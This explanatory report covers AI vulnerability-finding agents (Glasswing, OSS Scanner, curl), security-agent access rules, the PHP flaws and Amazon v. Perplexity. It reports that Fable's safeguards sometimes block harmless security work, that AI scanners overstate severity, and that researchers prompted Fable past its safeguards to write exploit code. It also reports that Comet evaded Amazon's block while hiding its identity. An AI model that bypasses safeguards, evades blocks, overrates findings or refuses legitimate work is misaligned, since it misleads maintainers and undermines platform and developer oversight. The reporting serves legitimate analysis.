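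The models are least reliable at rating severity. As of May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. An exaggerated rating is a problem even when the bug is real, because maintainers use severity to decide what to look at first.

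### The dispute over VulnCheck's figures

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed Glasswing since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had made only 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. It calls this "a staggering failure".

The 7,349 are entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list that accompanies the dashboard. Most are public only in a limited sense. Each entry is a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the details of one finding, and nobody can work backwards from it to the flaw. When Anthropic eventually publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they match the earlier entry. The ledger omits the project's name and the type of bug until the time allowed for a fix has run out.

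Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the number of entries with each status, and Anthropic's glossary explains most of them:

| Status in the ledger | Entries | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 4,866 | Anthropic has sent the report, and the ledger doesn't mark the flaw as fixed |
| Pre-disclosure | 193 | The maintainer hasn't received the report yet |
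| Fixed | 217 | The ledger marks the flaw as fixed |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | The same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings |
| Withdrawn | 419 | Anthropic retracted the entry, the issue was already known, or an edited entry replaced it |

VulnCheck's numbers are accurate, apart from a table that gives 1,670 duplicates where the text has 1,654. Some of its conclusions are less well supported. It reports that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's count of flaws patched by maintainers rose by 208 over that period, from the 421 quoted in Garrity's September article to 629. Anthropic doesn't explain why the ledger marks so many fewer flaws as fixed than the dashboard counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from delays in updating the ledger and how much from a difference in definition.

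VulnCheck also treats the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports wait, but a duplicate in the ledger is a bug that Anthropic listed twice. Flaws that were already known are recorded under "withdrawn". Other people do find some flaws first, and Garrity identified 18 that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

This makes Anthropic's delay look more reasonable, but it reflects worse on the company's sorting. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. In November the dashboard showed 3,225, after Anthropic stopped counting some reports it had withdrawn and many it had found to be duplicates of its other findings. Some maintainers may already have spent time reading the duplicates.

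VulnCheck, which uses sources beyond the ledger, attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442. Garrity takes the low number of attacks as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because Glasswing is meant to fix flaws before attackers can use them, so there would also be few attacks if it succeeded. The low CVE count is also weak evidence, because projects can fix a flaw without publishing a CVE.

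A more basic objection is that the ledger covers only Anthropic's own work on open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners find and quietly repair in their private code. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) makes this point when comparing VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard. Anthropic had not responded to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared.

The objection has some merit, because companies do seem to repair their own code faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to the fact that companies don't depend on volunteers to fix their code. But private fixes are weak public evidence because outsiders can't see them. Schneier complained in June that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'", and that remains largely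 true of the partners' results.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 findings reported to them. This is the fairest comparison, because they can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, but even this more favourable figure is low. Some of the unpatched findings are recent, and some may never need a security fix.

### Why reports pile up

In May, Anthropic already described the human work of checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the bottleneck. High- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down.

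The gap between candidate flaws found and those reviewed has since widened. In early October Anthropic had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November it had almost 9,000 more candidates, but outside firms had still reviewed fewer than 6,400. The firms had also confirmed thousands more bugs than had reached maintainers after review. Some of the bugs in this backlog were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many others.

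More computing power can extend the list of candidate flaws almost indefinitely. It helps less with the later stages, much as a large amount of new code does little for a software company whose reviewers are already busy.

Anthropic responded on 8 October by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to open-source projects without human review. Maintainers check the reports instead, which removes the queue at Anthropic. Projects must ask to join and can pause the reports or leave. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

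In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, checked 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, all rated high or critical in severity. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as people's and sometimes better.

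### Forty-five reports for curl

Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers had mixed experiences with AI reports before OSS Scanner. In May, Mythos Preview produced five findings about curl that the accompanying analysis called confirmed. After hours of checking, the maintainers concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low.

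Over the summer, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, and "nothing much happened really", according to *A curling plant* (Bressers, 2026), a podcast episode with two curl developers. They told Bressers that finding a vulnerability had become much cheaper, while fixing one still cost the same. In late October, curl began accepting reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche".

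That month curl joined OSS Scanner. Early on 5 November the curl project received one email with 45 reports of vulnerabilities and 23 of ordinary bugs. Stenberg, who describes the result in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, entered the 45 reports into the project's public tracker over several days so that the team wouldn't get them all at once.

VulnCheck's article appeared while the maintainers were still working. By then the project had published 34 of the reports. It had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were waiting. The maintainers later reached a verdict on all 45:

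| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| A bug with no security consequence | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

A report that curl rejects as a vulnerability can still describe a real bug. The scanner had identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, and Stenberg considers the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. About 80% of them described bugs with no security consequence, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of that difference arises because curl has been raising its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability.

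These results are compatible with the penetration testers' much higher score. The testers looked only at findings the scanner rated high or critical, while it had rated 44 of the curl reports low and one medium. Many people and tools had also already searched curl for flaws.

The fix suggested in the incorrect report would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability the report described. A maintainer in a hurry, or an agent with permission to apply suggested fixes, could have made curl less safe by accepting it, so somebody has to read every report.

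The other 41 real problems needed fixing. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a report that Stenberg found far too long, then write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote. He adds that users typically report problems they have run into, while an AI tends to find ones nobody has experienced, so its reports are often less urgent. If the findings stay this trivial, curl may reconsider taking part.

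Maintainers can also use AI to reduce the work. Curl uses AI tools alongside human reviewers to check proposed changes, and Stenberg says the tools catch bugs that people would otherwise have merged. Seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million in March for sorting and repairing flaws in open-source software, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic has since committed a further $35 million in credits for its own services. These credits can cover scans and draft patches, but not the time volunteers spend deciding whether a patch is safe.

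### Permission to search, and the decision to disclose

Open-source licences let anyone copy and study a program, so an agent can search curl's code without permission from its maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows the company to search closed software only with authorisation. A Glasswing partner that scans its own product can give that authorisation itself.

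This agent therefore inherits much less authority than OpenClaw or Claude Code. It doesn't need a maintainer's password, and changes to its copy don't affect the software that people use. Only the maintainers can accept a patch. They also generally make the final decision on severity and on whether to publish an advisory.

The agent's findings are still sensitive. As with Copilot, the main risk is a leak, because a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to an attacker. The hashes in the ledger let Anthropic commit to its findings without publishing that list.

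The licence allows Anthropic to search the code, but it doesn't oblige a volunteer to read what the agent finds. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Its policy is that a human researcher should generally review each report first, although most of those on the November dashboard were sent directly. The curl project asked for its 45 reports, and Stenberg thinks other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws.

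People at Anthropic decide when to publish details of a flaw, within limits the company has set for itself. For flaws it reports before the end of 2026, maintainers have 90 days before Anthropic can publish the details. Unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner have no such deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

From 1 January 2027, the target falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, or ends when a patch is released, if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so users have time to install the patch.

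There is a good argument for shorter deadlines, because a flaw that one agent has found easily may not stay secret for 90 days. But shorter deadlines also require maintainers to work faster when some have asked for fewer reports. Serious Mythos findings took an average of about two weeks to patch in May, so a one-month deadline is comfortable for a project with one report but much less so for a project with forty-five.

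## Who may use a security agent: access rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot

Summer Yue's email agent disobeyed her, but a security agent can do serious harm while following its instructions perfectly if the user has no right to the system it is examining. The usual protections for personal agents don't help much here, because the user will approve the permission prompt and can switch off the sandbox. Someone else has to do the checking, and at present that is mostly the company that makes the model.

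### Why a finding serves both sides

Suppose a flaw in the bookshop's picture library could let an outsider take control of the shop's server. The library's maintainer needs the agent's report to write and test a fix, but a criminal could use the same report to break into the shop. A penetration tester with a signed contract and a thief may also make the same request for proof that a flaw is real, and the model has no information beyond the request.

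The defender has more left to do than the attacker, because the maintainer has to release a fix and then every site that uses the library has to install it, while the attacker needs only one site that hasn't. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. Patching in a hurry also has risks, and the paper links November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator to the rush.

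Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, under an agreement called an embargo. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes now protect less than they did. Open-source projects do much of their work in public, and an agent can turn small clues about a flaw into working attack code.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI limit this danger in different ways:

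| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the company checks | Organisations that want Mythos | People and organisations that want fewer refusals or a specialist model | Nobody who downloads the model |
| What it limits | The security work Fable will do | The security work its models will do for unverified users | The attack material in the model's training |
| What it can still withdraw | Access to both models | Access to its models, for everyone or for one user | Only its own apps and online service |
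| What it can't recall | Flaws and code that users already have | Flaws and code that users already have | Every downloaded copy of the model |

### Anthropic: one model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable's safeguards stop everyday programmers from using it to hack infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including Glasswing partners. Because the underlying model is the same, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards could use some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved users.

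Researchers at Amazon soon got past them to a limited extent, using prompts that led Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic, the US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The controls barred foreigners from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains.

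The government later let trusted US organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were available again from 1 July, with further restrictions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Anthropic tested older and smaller models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The company had an interest in getting its products back on sale, but other researchers could repeat the test because most of those models were publicly available. If Anthropic is right, the order took two models away from defenders to prevent something an attacker could have done with a cheaper model.

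Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that Fable's safeguards also block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. This mostly affects people outside the Mythos programme. A developer who wants to confirm a flaw in the bookshop's own site may not get the answer that a Glasswing partner would get to the same question.

### OpenAI: more access for people who identify themselves

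OpenAI varies what its models will do according to who is asking. Its standard models refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and automated monitors look for suspicious activity. When OpenAI introduced its scheme for trusted users, it acknowledged that these measures could hinder legitimate security work.

Individuals can verify their identity, and businesses can apply for a whole team. SecurityBrief US reports that approved users get versions of existing models with fewer interruptions. Users in higher tiers can also request a specialist model that refuses fewer requests and can examine compiled software when the source code isn't available.

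In June 2026 that specialist model was GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) recommends the ordinary GPT-5.5, with trusted access, for most defenders. It reserves the Cyber version for verified defenders whose authorised work requires it, with closer monitoring and review. The two models' test scores suggest what the extra checks protect:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
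|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The gap is widest in the last row, which covers the work most useful to an attacker. Some of the gap may come from GPT-5.5 refusing tasks rather than failing at them, since OpenAI designed the Cyber version to be more permissive. Either way, verification makes more difference to exploiting a flaw than to finding one.

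Applicants must supply extra identification and explain their professional reason for wanting access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. An approved employee may turn dishonest, or somebody may steal an approved credential. Under the contract, if anyone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover the resulting claims from third parties, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This gives customers a strong reason to guard their credentials.

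Many organisations benefit from these models without using them directly. Security companies in OpenAI's partner programme build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their own products. Their customers get the protection, but only the partner can instruct the model.

Codex Security is OpenAI's agent for finding and repairing flaws in a developer's own code. It first builds a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and how they might reach it. It then looks for plausible flaws, checks whether an attacker could reach the affected code, gathers evidence, and writes and tests a patch. People choose which findings to pursue and which changes to apply, so the decision stays with the maintainer, as it does in Glasswing.

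By June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automatic count put the number of fixed findings above 500,000. These figures are far larger than Anthropic's for open-source software, but the two sets aren't comparable. OpenAI doesn't report how serious the findings were or how often the automatic count was wrong.

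### Moonshot: a weaker attacker that anyone can download

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download them and, with enough computing power, run a private copy. Identity checks would do little to restrict access, because anyone who passed one could share the files.

Moonshot limited what Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in late October 2026, learned by removing cyberattack material from its training data, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. It therefore reduced the new model's gain over Kimi K3 from 57.5 percentage points to 48, or by about a sixth.

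Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch. He also notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures at the time, because Moonshot had only promised to release the weights by 4 November.

The British and American AI safety institutes had already evaluated Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was the strongest open-weight model they had tested for hacking, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. TechInformed reports that it completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading US models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if a person directed it to and gave it access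 to the network.

Removing knowledge suits an open-weight model better than training it to refuse. Forkast notes that users can quickly strip the safeguards from such a model and run it offline, where nobody can monitor it. Removed knowledge is probably harder to restore, although a well-funded group could train the model further. If 81% turns out to be too high, Moonshot can improve its next release, but it can't change existing copies of this one.

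Defenders benefit from that permanence. A hospital in Europe could use a downloaded model to check its private code without sending the code to anyone, and no export order could cut off its access to the model partway through.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a serious flaw while auditing PHP's code for OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, in which security researchers help open-source maintainers. PHP's maintainers eventually fixed two flaws, each rated 9.2 out of 10, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

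Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes the discovery and repair. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collects dated reports of attacks from Amazon and others. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Calif finds the first flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Some weeks later | Google's security company Wiz independently finds both flaws, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
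| 17 October | Somebody tries to use the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| Last two days before the fix | Websites start going offline as a precaution |
| 21 October, from 02:00 UTC | Amazon sees exploit code and further attempts, apparently from several attackers |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The embargo ends, and PHP releases the fixes |
| 25 October | Researchers at the security company Dream find signs of a successful attack on 25 servers |

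According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the maintainers worked on the fixes for two months while Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections. Everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret so that they could be announced together with the fixes. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they nearly succeeded.

When word leaked, site owners had to protect themselves before they had a patch. The EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Wikimedia kept some supporting services offline until it could patch them safely (EconoTimes, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*, 2026). Going offline is expensive, but a site can reverse it in minutes,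 unlike a theft of customer data.

Despite the alarm, the only confirmed successful attacks as of 26 October were on decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers broke in 35 times. Karimi had set up the decoys to be easy to attack, so the break-ins showed that the flaws could be exploited, but not that attacks would work reliably elsewhere.

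By that morning, a Dutch research lab had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim on 25 October because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

In a report that Tsai added to his collection on 13 November, Dream presented evidence that an apparently Chinese group, helped by AI, had taken full control of 25 servers, some in an environment connected to the US government. The group combined the PHP flaws with another vulnerability. If this one company's account is correct, there were victims a day before the press was reporting none. Twenty-five servers is still very few for a language as common as PHP. In December Irei was asking whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction. That question can't be answered from the low count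 alone, since some attacks failed only because people had patched or disconnected their servers in time.

Tighter limits on access to specialist models would probably not have kept the first flaw hidden. Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, and it said its knowledge of PHP's history helped more than the model did. Wiz's independent discovery shows that other skilled people could find the flaws too. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker of 17 October learned of them. The information may have leaked, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently.

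OpenAI has since focused on controlling access to the flaws AI finds, as well as to the model. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company published a five-stage plan for handling these flaws, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Each person told early can help prepare the defence but could also leak the flaw.

A flaw in Rejetto's file server, a free program for sharing files over the web, raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Mythos helped uncover the flaw, and attackers later exploited it, though they may have found it themselves rather than learned of it from the disclosure. Anthropic restricted the use of Mythos, but an attacker who already knows about a flaw doesn't need the model that helped find it.

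### Time to repair, and who has to wait

The main argument for restricting these agents, and for Glasswing, is that defenders need a head start on repairs. The PHP maintainers needed about two months to fix two flaws, even with a great deal of help. Most projects have less help and, since Glasswing, a longer queue of reports.

But that head start is short. Anthropic released Fable only two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and Wiz needed only weeks to find what Calif had found. Restricting access therefore helps most when the people inside the programme spend that time fixing flaws. If they use it to find thousands more flaws than anyone can fix, they leave more for an attacker with the next model to be able to rediscover.

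In *Daybreak*, OpenAI argues against narrow access, saying that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". OpenAI gains customers if that argument prevails, but the problem is real. A large bank can join Glasswing or hire a partner firm, while the volunteers who maintain a small software library, or a clinic with one IT worker, may not know such programmes exist. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, which addresses the price but not the time needed to apply and act on the findings.

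Meanwhile, developers are improving open models without needing anyone's approval. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in late July and its much more capable successor about three months later. A score on one hacking test doesn't translate directly into successful attacks, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading US models in the institutes' evaluation. But a defender who waits six months for access to a restricted model may by then face attackers using a free model of similar strength.

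This favours restrictions that are brief and easy to loosen, with access going first to maintainers, whatever their size, of software that many others depend on. Companies should be more cautious about publishing weights. If Anthropic restricts Mythos too tightly, it can quickly admit more defenders, but Moonshot cannot recall weights it has already published.

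## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether the user's permission is enough

Amazon wants to decide which AI agents may shop in its online store, much as Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their security agents. It wants this control even when a customer has chosen the agent and logged it in. Its lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company that makes the Comet browser, tests how far the authority an agent inherits from its user extends on a website the user doesn't own.

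### Shopping inside a customer's account

Comet has a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can operate websites for the user. When a customer logged in to Amazon asks it to find a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, according to the appeals court's opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant can also submit an order if the customer asks.

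The Assistant doesn't need its own Amazon account. Websites recognise a logged-in visitor by cookies, small pieces of data stored in the browser. As Educated Guesswork explains, an agent that shares the user's cookies and passwords browses the web much as the user does.

In late 2024, an earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon. Amazon objected, partly because customers could have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account, and Perplexity agreed to stop. Comet avoids that problem by using the customer's own account, but this raises the question of whether customers may share their access.

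Kaba's letter alleges that Amazon noticed Comet in its store in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025.

### The customer's permission and the shop's

Perplexity argued that a user's AI assistant "has exactly the same permissions you have" in a blog post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. The company compared using an assistant to hiring an employee. It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

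Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, and it also wants to decide whether to allow them at all. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay within the public parts of the site. An agent could identify itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website what software is visiting. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

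Perplexity's argument depends on customers being able to pass their access to Amazon on to an agent. They may not be able to, because Amazon grants that access on terms that exclude agents like Comet.

Amazon's comparison is also imperfect. It likens shopping agents to food delivery apps, which respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A delivery app is a business that stands between the customer and the restaurant, much as Perplexity did with "Buy with Pro". Comet is closer to a customer's own browser being operated by someone else.

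Amazon has a better case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for having the power to refuse them. A shop that knows an agent is placing an order can watch for signs of prompt injection or ask the customer to confirm. But identification also makes it easy for a shop to shut out a competitor's agent, so Perplexity had a practical reason not to identify its own.

### The injunction and the appeal

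Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would keep Comet out of customers' accounts while the case continued. To grant one, a judge has to predict who will win and weigh the harm to each side, without deciding the case.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals decision about a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. The court held that the company broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. According to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*, Chesney likewise found that a customer's permission to use an account did not necessarily amount to authorisation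 from Amazon.

The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. Three of the court's judges overturned the order on 4 August.

The judges did not decide whether the customer's permission was enough, because they held that Perplexity probably wasn't accessing Amazon's computers at all. The CFAA applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. However advanced the Assistant is, the judges wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The customer uses the tool, so the customer accesses Amazon. The claim under the California law failed for much the same reason.

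The judges also considered the consequences of Amazon's reading of the CFAA. Because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, that reading might expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent. Courts generally resolve doubts about a criminal law's meaning in favour of the accused. The judges concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

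The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the decision because large companies often use the CFAA to threaten people who build useful tools. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, is less sure what its effect will be. He points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets, even though, in his reading, the brokers ran the software themselves.

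The reasoning depends heavily on where the agent runs. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, notes that the Assistant worked through the browser on the user's computer, so Perplexity did "not directly communicate with Amazon's servers". Instinct and OpenAI's dots run in the cloud. If one of them opened Amazon's website from there, its maker would have a weaker claim that only the customer was accessing the store, even if the customer had given the same instruction.

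### Where the case stands in December 2026

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, and the case continued in the district court.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal because the judges limited their ruling to the evidence they had about how the Assistant works. The new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. No court appears to have ruled on it by early December.

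| Issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether Perplexity broke the hacking laws | The appeals court thinks it probably didn't, but there is no final judgment |
| Whether Comet posed as Google Chrome and evaded a block | Amazon alleges this |
| Whether Perplexity misled the appeals court | Amazon alleges this |
| Whether Perplexity is liable under contract or other law | Undecided |
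| Whether customers break Amazon's terms by using Comet | Undecided, though Amazon says unauthorised agents violate them |
| Whether Amazon has to let agents in | No court in this case has ordered it to |

On the evening of 20 September, the day before it filed its amended complaint against Perplexity, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

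The appeals court noted that Amazon could still control access through "private terms of service for its users". If a customer's use of an agent broke those terms, Amazon might close the customer's account or, in theory, sue for breach of contract. A retailer has little reason to sue its own shoppers, but losing an account can be a serious penalty for someone with years of purchases in it.

Congress could settle some of this. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would create a federal framework for agents that serve consumers.

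### Human agents and electronic agents

Perplexity's comparison with an employee suggests a relationship that the law has governed for centuries. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for somebody else, called the principal, under that person's control. If a café owner sends an assistant to buy coffee on the café's account, the purchase binds the owner. The owner may be bound even if the assistant buys the wrong beans, because the supplier had good reason to think the assistant was allowed to place the order.

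The assistant also has duties to the owner, including following instructions, taking reasonable care and being loyal. An assistant who chose a supplier in return for a secret commission would break the duty of loyalty. The owner might have to pay the supplier, but could then claim the loss from the assistant.

Software can place the same order, but it has no legal duties. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* says courts are unlikely to treat AI agents as legal persons, because the agents can't pay damages or appear in court. Kolt (2026) still finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as how much discretion an agent has and what information it has that its user lacks. The usual remedies, such as monitoring employees and rewarding good work, are less suited to AI agents, which may act too fast for anyone to follow and make decisions that nobody can interpret.

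US law on electronic transactions avoids the question of whether a program is a legal person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they had agreed to. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

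These laws were meant for predictable programs, such as a stock system that reorders paper when supplies run low. The person who set the rule intended the kind of order it would produce. The official comments on the 1999 model law describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. They also note that programs might come to act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition. Neither law directly explains when a choice the user never intended is still the user's act.

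### The wrong charger

Suppose a customer tells Comet, "Buy a charger for my laptop, under $30." The Assistant finds one for $27 and orders it through the customer's Amazon account, but the charger was made for a similar laptop and doesn't fit. Some real purchases have gone wrong in a similar way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a Washington Post column about an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

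The customer probably has to pay for the charger. The customer chose the agent, logged it in and told it to buy something, and the seller received an ordinary order from the customer's account without seeing the instruction. For the same reason, the customer would probably have to pay even if the Assistant had spent $45 and broken the one limit the customer stated exactly.

However, the customer authorised a charger that fits, and a court could decide that buying a different one wasn't the customer's act. If a human assistant had bought it, the seller could answer that the assistant appeared to have authority. It is less certain how that doctrine applies to software that the seller may not know is there. A court that sees the agent as a tool would have a simpler answer, since people are generally responsible for what they do with their tools. The Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant as a tool,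 but only in applying the hacking laws.

The customer would have a better chance if the seller had reason to notice the mistake. An order for one $27 charger looks normal, but an order for 300 from a household account might not. The seller would also have more reason to notice a wrong charger if the agent identified itself and passed on the customer's laptop model.

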